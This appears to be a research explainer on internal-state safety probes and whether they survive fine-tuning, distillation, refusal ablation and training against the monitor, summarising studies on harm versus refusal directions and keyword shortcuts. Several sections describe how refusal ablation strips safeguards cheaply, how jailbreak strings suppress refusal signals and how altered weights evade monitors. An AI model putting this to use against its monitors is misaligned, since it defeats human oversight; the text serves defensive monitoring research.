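# Do internal-state safety monitors still work after a model has been fine-tuned or edited?

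## What an internal-state monitor is, and how third parties change a model's weights

An internal-state safety monitor is a small program that runs alongside a language model and flags harmful requests based on the model's internal calculations, not the text of the request. A developer usually fits the monitor to one version of one model. Other people then train that model further, strip out its refusals, or turn it into a different product. Whoever runs the monitor on the altered model has to decide whether its warnings are still reliable.

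A model's weights are the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same from one request to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each request using those weights and the request's text. The monitor reads the activations, so a third party who changes the weights can disrupt the monitor without modifying it.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to the list and passes the sum to the next layer. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examined open models whose residual streams are between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers wide. At a given layer, a request can therefore be represented as a point, or one point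 per token, in a space of several thousand dimensions.

A probe is a small classifier that takes such a point and predicts something about the request, here whether it is harmful. The usual kind is linear, and its whole calculation is

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation vector, w is a list of the same length that belongs to the probe, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x multiplies each activation by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. If the score lies above a chosen threshold, the monitor flags the request.

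The developer can find w by logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the scores predict the labels on a set of example requests as well as possible. A cruder method needs no fitting at all. One averages the activations over the harmful examples, averages them over the harmless ones, and subtracts:

w = mean(x over harmful requests) − mean(x over harmless requests)

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) computes the difference-in-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts for each safety concept. One pair, for example, matches a question about building a bomb at home with one about building a birdhouse at home. This direction points from the harmless requests towards the harmful ones and gives a simple estimate of the harm direction, which differs from the refusal direction that governs whether the model declines to answer.

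Suppose the residual stream has only three numbers. Harmful examples average (2, 3, 1) and harmless ones average (0, 1, 0), so the difference is w = (2, 2, 1). Setting b = −6.5 puts the score of zero halfway between the two averages, so the average harmful request scores 4.5 and the average harmless one scores −4.5. A new request with activations (1.5, 2, 1) scores 3 + 4 + 1 − 6.5 = 1.5. The monitor flags it if the threshold is 0 but not if the threshold is 2.

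Activations of (2.5, 1, 1) would also have given a score of 1.5. Tsatsos points out that a linear probe's score depends only on the part of x that lies along w, so moving x in a perpendicular direction does not change the score. In a space of several thousand dimensions, nearly all directions are perpendicular or nearly perpendicular to w.

Requests usually contain many tokens, so a monitor has to combine many vectors into one score. Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight tokens, while Messenger uses only the final token. This choice can determine whether the monitor works. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for cyber-attack requests, some of them buried in very long prompts full of code. A linear probe that averaged over every token missed 99% of the buried attacks, presumably because a few harmful tokens have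 little effect on such an average. Taking the peak of a moving average instead cut the misses to under 2%, but also flagged about 14% of harmless long prompts. A non-linear probe that looked for the highest-scoring window of ten tokens missed about 3% of the attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless prompts.

### Two measures that can disagree

Most of the experiments on altered models report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one.

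The other measure is the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR). This is the share of harmful requests that score above a threshold set so that exactly 1% of harmless requests score above it.

For two hypothetical monitors, the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold that flags 1% of these requests is 2.33. The monitors differ only in how they score harmful requests.

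| | Mean harmful score | Spread (standard deviation) | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor A | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 37% |
| Monitor B | 3.5 | 3 | 0.87 | 65% |

Monitor A ranks harmful requests above harmless ones more reliably than Monitor B, but it catches far fewer of them. Its scores for harmful requests are slightly higher than its scores for harmless ones across almost the whole range, yet most are below the threshold of 2.33. Monitor B gives many harmful requests very high scores and about one in eight a score below the harmless average. Those low scores reduce its AUROC, but they reduce the number of requests it catches no more than scores just below the threshold would.

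The second measure is much more relevant to anyone who plans to act on the flags. At a 1% FPR, a service with a million harmless requests a day would get 10,000 false alarms, which many operators would find too many. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds with a formula that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR can both miss a score shift, such as a rise of 1 in every score that Monitor A produces, for harmful and harmless requests alike. The ranking doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.92. TPR at 1% FPR also stays at 37% if the threshold is raised from 2.33 to 3.33. If the threshold stays at 2.33, the monitor flags 9% of harmless requests instead of 1%. Evaluators will overlook this shift unless they also report the monitor's performance at the threshold actually in use.

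### Monitors that developers already run

Probes of this kind are already used outside the laboratory. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the AI company Anthropic uses to guard its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a smaller language model that Anthropic fine-tuned. The final score combines the scores from both, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

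Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability.

Internal-state monitors are attractive because they need little extra computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, so the monitor adds only the dot product. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of the open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier built on a small language model.

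Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They write that the findings informed the misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini, so their error rates describe the research probes and may not apply to the deployed ones. In their tests, a probe that passed fewer than one in ten requests to a full language model missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone. They say their techniques do not much reduce the risk from attackers who adapt to the monitor.

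Anthropic and Google control the weights of the models they monitor, so they know when the weights change and can fit a new probe each time. A company that hosts a model altered by a customer or a stranger may not know what was changed or how the old probe will behave.

### The ways people change the weights

An altered model, in what follows, is any copy whose weights someone has changed since the monitor was built. The changes that matter here are these:

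- Instruction tuning. A developer takes a base model, which merely continues text, and trains it on example conversations, and often on human ratings of its answers, until it behaves as a chat assistant.
- Distillation. Someone trains the model on text that a stronger model has written. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned existing open models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1, and Tsatsos used the results to test whether probes carry over.
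- Refusal ablation. Someone estimates the refusal direction and edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along it. The edit needs no further training, and people often call the result an abliterated model.
- Harmful fine-tuning. Someone trains the model further on examples in which the assistant complies with harmful requests. A customer may do this deliberately, or may upload a data set without noticing what is in it.
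- Training that uses the monitor's own score. Someone who has a copy of the monitor builds its output into the training objective and so rewards the model for activations that the monitor rates as harmless.

Instruction tuning and distillation are ordinary product development, and the people who do them usually aren't trying to defeat a monitor. Refusal ablation and deliberate harmful fine-tuning target the model's refusals. Changes that target the monitor itself are much harder for it to withstand.

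Much fine-tuning, both harmless and harmful, uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix, trains two thin matrices beside it, and adds their product to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The result fits in a small file that a host can load on top of the unaltered model.

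10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 repositories connected with the removal of safety training on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. The total includes 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies of other models in the count, and 178 data sets. An AI classifier sorted 17,727 candidates found through keyword searches and crawls of known publishers, so some entries are probably misfiled.

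WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Both this count and the previous one are large, but this one covers only refusal ablation, while the other covers every method of removing safety training.

The growth has a fairly clear cause, a free tool named Heretic that reduced refusal ablation to a single typed command in November 2025. Before then, ablation took some knowledge of how a model works inside. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

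Quantisation also matters for monitoring. It compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A host that downloads an altered model from a public site will often get one that someone has also quantised, so the host has at least two changes to consider.

### Who is in a position to run a monitor

A probe needs the model's activations, which only the party running the model has. A customer who uses the model through an ordinary web interface sees only the input and output text, so they cannot run a probe.

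A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is the best placed to monitor the altered model. It trains a copy of the model on the customer's data and serves that copy from its own machines, so it has the original weights, the altered weights and the training data. It can apply the existing probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or train a new one on the altered model's activations (a refitted probe).

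A company that hosts altered versions of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also controls the computation and can read activations. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a business that offers versions of open models such as GLM-5.3 with the guardrails removed, through a browser or a programming interface. Customers can set up their own guardrails in the company's moderation layer, and a probe could in principle be added there. Another host, Venice.ai, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known producer, as 10a Labs reports, and sells access to it. A host that can run a monitor may not want to. A firm whose selling point is that its models never refuse will not block everything a probe flags, though it may still want to know when a customer is planning an attack on people.

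The last group is auditors, outside examiners who have access to the weights and can run the altered model on their own hardware and record any of its activations. Probes suit this work because, as Tsatsos notes, they need only a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input. But refitting a probe for each new release means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting the probe all over again, so an auditor with many models to examine would rather keep using the probe it has.

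Users who download a model and run it at home can leave the monitor out, so a more robust probe would make no difference. Such use is common. Of the 1,643 applications built on uncensored models that 10a Labs found on the code-sharing site GitHub, 43% mention in their documentation Ollama, a tool that people mostly use to run models on their own computers. A monitor's robustness matters when someone other than the user controls the computation or examines the weights. In practice, these are hosts, fine-tuning services and auditors.

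## Choosing the signal: recognition of harm or the decision to refuse

Before collecting training examples, the builder of a monitor has to decide what the probe should detect. When a chat model receives a request for bomb-making instructions, its activations reflect both that the request is harmful and that the model is about to refuse it. In an unaltered chat model these two signals almost always occur together, so a builder can fit a probe to one while thinking it detects the other. The mistake only becomes visible when one signal occurs without the other, as happens in a model altered to stop it refusing.

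### The direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, located the refusal signal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Their method relies on the chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens placed around each request to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's answer begins. The markers after the request have no subject matter of their own, but their activations draw on everything before them and are the last the model computes before it starts to answer.

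Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. At every layer, and at every marker token after the request, they computed the difference-in-means direction between the two groups. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, so it had 160 candidate directions. They tested the candidates on 64 more requests and chose the one whose removal made refusals of harmful requests least likely. The chosen direction also had to cause refusals when added to harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might just represent the first word of a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". In nine of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the last token before the answer.

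Call this direction r and scale it to length 1. Removing it from the activations x means subtracting the part of x that lies along r:

x′ = x − (r·x) r

If r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (3, 4, 2), then r·x = 5, and subtracting 5r from x leaves x′ = (0, 0, 2). Arditi and colleagues removed the direction r in this way at every layer and every token while the model ran. Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%, and the share of its answers that a separate safety classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. In the reverse test, they added the direction to the activations for 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

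These interventions show that changing the activations along the direction changes whether the model refuses, whereas a probe's accuracy would only have shown a correlation with refusal.

Anyone who has the weights can make the removal permanent by applying the same subtraction to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, a method called refusal ablation. Arditi and colleagues estimate that it costs less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion weights. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed in most of the 13 models, but scores on a truthfulness test fell in all of them.

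They acknowledge that the direction could represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger. They could not tell from their example requests, which they had sorted by harmfulness. The models refused nearly every harmful request, so sorting by refusal would have produced almost the same two groups.

### Harmful requests that get answers, and harmless ones that don't

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that they refused. For example, Llama 3 8B refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is a type of trade in financial options.

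Zhao and colleagues examined this model along with Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, reading the activations at the last token of the request and at the last marker token before the answer. At the end of the request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the last marker token they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. When the researchers left out the markers after the request, the models refused far less often, which fits the idea that the refusal decision forms at those markers.

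To score a single request for harm, Zhao and colleagues compared its activations with the average harmful and the average harmless activations, using the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The score is

harm score = average over layers of [cos(x, harmful average) − cos(x, harmless average)]

with x taken at the last token of the request. On Llama 2, harmless requests that the model refused had negative harm scores, and many harmful requests that it answered had positive ones. A monitor that reads refusal would have got both groups wrong.

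These results are correlations, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models by adding a direction to their activations as they ran. They computed a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the last marker token. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2. Adding either direction while Llama 3 processed harmless requests made it refuse, in up to 94% of cases with the harm direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harm direction was much less effective on the other two models.

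This doesn't separate the directions, because a model might refuse either because its activations now mark the request as harmful or because the steering triggered refusal wording directly. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test for which the two explanations predict opposite replies. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A steered model that treats a harmless request as harmful should say "Certainly", while one that is merely pushed towards refusal should say "No".

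On Qwen2, adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed replies from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Subtracting the harm direction from harmful requests produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues report similar results on the other models.

An independent attempt to repeat the test, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), had mixed results. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of replies on Qwen2.5 14B. On Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter version that compared it with random directions of the same length. The causal evidence for a separate harm signal is stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

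### What attacks do to each signal

Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal largely intact. Arditi and colleagues appended one string of nonsense text to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B. This reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length had little effect. A monitor that reads the refusal signal would have missed these attacks when they worked.

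Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on their models, with one exception. Nonsense strings and ready-made jailbreak templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, but the harm score stayed high in some cases. But prompts that used persuasive arguments to justify a harmful request sometimes lowered the harm score below zero as well.

Latent Guard is a detector that flags any request whose harm score is positive. Its developers compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with 8 billion weights. The figures below are the percentages of harmful requests that each detector caught.

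| Type of harmful request | Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful persuasion attacks | Latent Guard | 42 | 65 | 75 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 0 | 7 | 18 |
| Successful jailbreak templates | Latent Guard | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 76 | 50 | 91 |
| Other requests the model answered | Latent Guard | 94 | 59 | 55 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 46 | 37 | 59 |

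The bottom two rows matter most for altered models, because they cover harmful requests that a model answers without any attack. Latent Guard missed over 40% of these requests on two of the three models, so a harm signal that is separate from refusal can still be too weak for a monitor to rely on.

The harm signal also varies more than the refusal signal with the subject of the request. On Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues computed separate harm and refusal directions for each category of harm. The harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harm directions for the other categories, while the corresponding average for refusal directions was 0.89. A harm probe fitted on fraud and hacking may therefore miss violence, and Zhao and colleagues report that their detector can fail on kinds of example that were not in its training data. Its accuracy improved when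 the training examples included harmful requests that the models had answered.

### The reading method determines the direction

So far the two signals have differed both in where researchers read them and in how they labelled the examples. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) kept the labels the same and changed only the way of reading the activations. The study covers 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights, including a base, an instruction-tuned and an abliterated version from each of four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3).

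For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and tested them on 670 harmful and 750 harmless ones. Three of the five test sources were not used for fitting. Llorente-Saguer read the activations in four ways by combining two choices. The model received either the bare request or the request wrapped in the chat template, and the reading used either the last token alone or all the tokens, pooled by taking the highest value that each entry of the activation vector reaches anywhere in the request.

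Pooling over the bare request works on all three versions. With it, the best linear probes had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate. Llorente-Saguer then compared directions on the four instruction-tuned models, using the chat template throughout. The pooled direction and the last-token direction were 73° apart on average at the same layer.

| Instruction-tuned model | Angle between the two directions | AUROC of pooled direction on last-token activations | AUROC of last-token direction on pooled activations |
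|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 78° | 0.966 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 72° | 0.975 | 0.948 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77° | 0.996 | 0.921 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63° | 0.994 | 0.985 |

Two directions this far apart can each rank requests well on the other's activations because harmful requests can score higher than harmless ones along both. This is possible even when the directions are perpendicular, so a high AUROC does not show that a probe has found the one direction that matters.

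Llorente-Saguer also removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new probes to what was left. AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 for probes that read the last token in the chat template, including a drop from 0.999 to 0.601 on Llama 3.2. It changed by at most 0.02 for probes that pooled the tokens. An edit that removes one direction can therefore severely weaken a monitor that reads the last token but hardly affect one that pools the whole request.

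Llorente-Saguer concludes that the direction a probe finds is specific to the reading method and may not be a unique feature that the model uses. The angles between directions cannot show whether two methods pick up separate features or two views of the same one. An angle of 73° is a cosine of about 0.3, while two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. That difference would indicate overlap if activations spread evenly over all those dimensions, but they don't. Reblitz-Richardson found that in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, activations at the token before the answer vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, where the cosine of unrelated directions can reach 0.4.

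The token, layer, template and pooling rule are as much a part of a monitor as its weights. To measure how far a direction has rotated in an altered model, a host has to use the same four choices for both the original and the altered model. Otherwise it could find a difference of 70° that comes from the reading method rather than the alteration.

Avoiding the last token also reduced accuracy on the four instruction-tuned models. Probes that read the last token in the chat template were the most accurate, catching 91% of harmful requests at a 1% FPR, against 81% for probes that pooled over the bare request. Latent Guard caught only 58% on the same tests, so how a builder fits the probe can matter more than where it reads. All these tests used single, cleanly written requests in English.

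### Which signal exists before safety training

A monitor is more likely to keep working after a model is altered if the signal it reads does not depend on the training that the alteration undoes. Reblitz-Richardson investigated where both signals originate in OLMo-3. The research institute Ai2, which developed the model, has published copies saved at many points in training, so researchers can follow a direction from early pretraining, when the model only learns to predict text, to the finished chat model.

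In one part of the study, Reblitz-Richardson averaged activations over moral and neutral passages from three data sets to get three directions, then tracked the small subspace they span. The subspace's cosine with its final pretrained state was 0.869 after a thousand steps of pretraining and 0.999 by the end. Training on example conversations then rotated the subspace by about 40°, and later training on preferences and rewards barely moved it.

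Reblitz-Richardson infers that the refusal direction, by contrast, is largely built from scratch in post-training. The study computed a direction from the base model, using requests that a chat model would refuse and requests that it would answer, and compared it with the finished model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity was 0.155, an angle of about 81°. For unrelated directions with a similar spread, it would rarely exceed 0.07, so the base model has only a faint precursor of the refusal direction. Across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor converged on its final direction in the base model but moved no closer to the finished model's refusal direction.

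Arditi and colleagues had come to nearly the opposite view. They took the refusal directions of four chat models and measured how strongly the corresponding base models' activations pointed along them. Harmful requests already stood out from harmless ones, so they suggested that safety training repurposes an existing direction. The two findings may be compatible. Harmful and harmless requests can differ along one direction in the base model even if they differ most along another, distant direction, much as Llorente-Saguer's distant directions each separated the other's activations. The studies also used different models.

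On GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found that over 80% of the harm direction, which a monitor would read, lies outside the moral subspace. The stability of moral content in pretraining is therefore only indirect evidence about harm probes. Llorente-Saguer's base models are better evidence, because they had no refusal training and a probe fitted on each still reached an AUROC of at least 0.97.

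### What the refusal decision depends on

The choice of signal would matter less if refusal drew on everything in a model that distinguishes right from wrong. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether it does in OLMo-3, using 42 pairs of matched requests that called for opposite moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request's run into the other's and measured how far the model's refusal and moral-judgment signals each moved.

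Copying only the moral content, in its widest version of 16 directions, reproduced 66% of the full effect on judgment but 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow harm signal that lies mostly outside the moral content. The evidence is weak because the confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal includes zero, and because OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a separate test of harmful intent.

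Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposite result. Copying the moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while copying the harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Removing the refusal direction also reduced Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, but hardly changed OLMo-3's. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to decide. Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim on OLMo-3 alone and uses the other models to check its consistency. A builder using a Llama model has less reason to assume that an edit to refusal will leave everything else intact.

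### What speaks for each signal

The refusal signal predicts whether the model will refuse. In one of Zhao and colleagues' models, requests that the model refused had an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, compared with −0.14 for requests it answered. The direction is also similar across categories of harm, so finding it takes fewer kinds of examples. This is the right signal for a developer who wants to know whether a chat model is about to refuse, or is refusing too many harmless requests.

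The decision to refuse is a poor signal for finding harmful requests on an altered model, because it depends on safety tuning. A base model has at most a weak version of it, and refusal ablation targets it directly. Complete ablation removes the component of the activation x along the refusal direction r, so r·x is zero for every request. A frozen probe that points exactly along r would then give every request the same score, the constant b, whether or not the request is harmful.

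The harm signal is less useful than the refusal signal for predicting what the model will do next, and a probe for it needs examples from every category of harm the host cares about. But the harm signal is present in models that nobody has tuned to refuse, and in Llorente-Saguer's small models it remained after refusal ablation. A host that has to find harmful requests on altered copies should therefore start with a harm probe that reads the request itself, and fit it on examples that include harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. If the copy still has a refusal signal, the host can also run a refusal probe, which adds one dot product, to predict which flagged requests the model is likely to answer.

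## Checking that the monitor reads more than the words of the prompt

Before testing whether a harm probe still works on altered models, a host should check that the probe detects more than the words of the prompt. A classifier that only counts words doesn't use the model's activations, so it gives each prompt the same score even after someone fine-tunes the model, ablates its refusals or swaps it for another. A probe that only detects words such as "bomb" and "hack" would be nearly as stable, because every working copy of the model has to represent the words it receives, and it would therefore look robust in every test despite being a poor monitor.

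Suppose a word counter reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on some test set, while a probe reaches 0.99 on the original model and 0.97 on the altered one. The probe may have lost everything it detected beyond vocabulary, even though its AUROC fell by only 0.02. On a test set where the word counter reaches only 0.73, the same failure would lower the probe's AUROC to about 0.73, which would be easy to notice.

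A probe can even score well on a model that has learned almost nothing. Maruyama and Pace computed difference-in-means directions for 39 saved copies of OLMo 3 7B, from the start of training to the finished chat model. They took harmful prompts from BeaverTails, which is sorted by type of harm, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The directions reached an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher even in copies close to random initialisation, which can't have learned a concept of harm. Random weights still turn different words into different vectors, so a linear direction can detect words typical of harmful prompts. When a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, AUROC in the early copies fell to between 0.6 and 0.8.

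This study is a forum post that LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models, so it deserves less weight than a reviewed paper. But Maruyama and Pace have released their code, and anyone can repeat the test on a randomly initialised model.

### Datasets that give the label away

Harmful and harmless examples usually come from different collections, written by different people in different styles, so a probe can learn the style. Llorente-Saguer noticed that every prompt in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, while almost none of the Alpaca prompts do. Checking for the full stop alone separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation before fitting any probe, but a builder who skips this step could end up with a probe that detects punctuation.

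Other cues are harder to find and remove. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model processes, such as an email. Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to label its prompts correctly. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the raw activations with 89% accuracy.

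When Fomin split the prompts at random, so that every dataset appeared in both the training and the test data, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead trained the probe on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, AUROC fell to 0.912. The gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.165 across four models. Fomin tried standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets, but none closed the gap.

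### Unseen datasets and cleaned prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, make the best-known case that harm probes are keyword detectors. They trained linear classifiers on the last token's activations in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion weights, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts.

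Probes trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, ForbiddenQuestions or BeaverTails prompts, were tested on datasets not used in training. They caught between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43% of those in AdvBench. Detection depended heavily on which harmful collection was used for training. On every model, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 7.5% of the HarmBench requests, and the one trained on BeaverTails caught more.

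A Naive Bayes classifier, which only uses how often words and short phrases occur in each class, was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar datasets, mostly above 95%. So these datasets are easy to classify from wording alone, though this doesn't prove that the probes use the same cues.

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the probes relied on a prompt's wording rather than its harmful content. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes had evidently learned a style of instruction that was common in the harmful training examples. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of safe prompts that contained alarming vocabulary,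 such as "How to kill a Python process".

All these results are accuracies at one fixed threshold, so a shift in scores between datasets could account for part of the collapse. The monitor may also have usually scored a harmful prompt higher than its own cleaned version. Testing this requires comparing the two scores within each matched pair.

### Harmful and harmless prompts that share their words

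XSTest is a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. "How can I kill a person?" is the unsafe counterpart of the question about the Python process. Tsatsos trained probes and text-only classifiers on XSTest and tested both on prompt types left out of training. The best text-only classifier, a logistic regression on sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUROC of 0.728. A classifier that used only prompt length did no better than chance.

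Tsatsos then applied the same classifiers to OR-Bench, whose prompts were written using a different method. This test set has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. The last column of the table gives the share of the benign prompts that each classifier flagged at its default threshold.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Benign OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
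| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | |

On XSTest, the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text-only baseline, and they beat it in all eight test groups on all four models. On OR-Bench, the margin shrinks to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama it is within the margin of error. The probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so an operator who tested only on ordinary traffic would miss the false positives on benign prompts that sound alarming. Some of these flags may be correct, because the labels come from OR-Bench's automated moderation.

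Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used stricter pairs, in which both requests cover the same topic in similar wording but only one asks for something harmful. For example, a request to adapt a malicious program for an attack uses much the same words as a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs and Schwarz reviewed each one. Schwarz fitted the probes to AdvBench and Alpaca using Llorente-Saguer's pooling method, again leaving out final punctuation. The five models had 7 to 32 billion weights, and two were abliterated.

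AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on the broad test data, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in roughly 83% to 93% of pairs, so the probes picked up something about the request beyond its topic. But no single threshold separated the harmful requests from the harmless ones well. The thresholds Schwarz had set on the broad data caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of the 70 on Llama 3.1 8B.

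The same probes rarely flagged the safe prompts in XSTest, so a monitor that passes XSTest may still wrongly flag the work of a security analyst or a content moderator.

### Typing errors

Typos test the opposite weakness, because they change a prompt's characters but not its meaning. A probe that read only meaning would not be affected by them. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious prompts, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. The probe read the last token of the user's message. They then added an average of 3.3 small errors to each test prompt, such as replacing a letter in the last word with one from a neighbouring key, or a question mark with a full stop.

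When prompts were misspelt, the share of malicious prompts the monitor caught at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although AUROC only fell from 0.998 to 0.9925. Resetting the threshold does not recover the loss. Misspellings had much less effect on how the models themselves interpreted requests. In a separate test on three models, another language model compared the answers to clean and misspelt prompts, some with far more errors than in the first test, and judged that the model had interpreted the request the same way in 95% of cases.

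The probe fails because it uses only the last token's activations. One wrong letter rotated the activations at the affected token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. A mistake near the end of the message therefore has almost its full effect on the probe. Probes that combined the activations of all the tokens lost at most half a percentage point.

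That advantage depends on how a probe combines the tokens. When David and colleagues misspelt every second word, probes that weight some tokens more than others, or pick out the highest-scoring ones, lost about 4 points. The last-token probe lost 7, and a non-linear probe that averages over all tokens lost 17.

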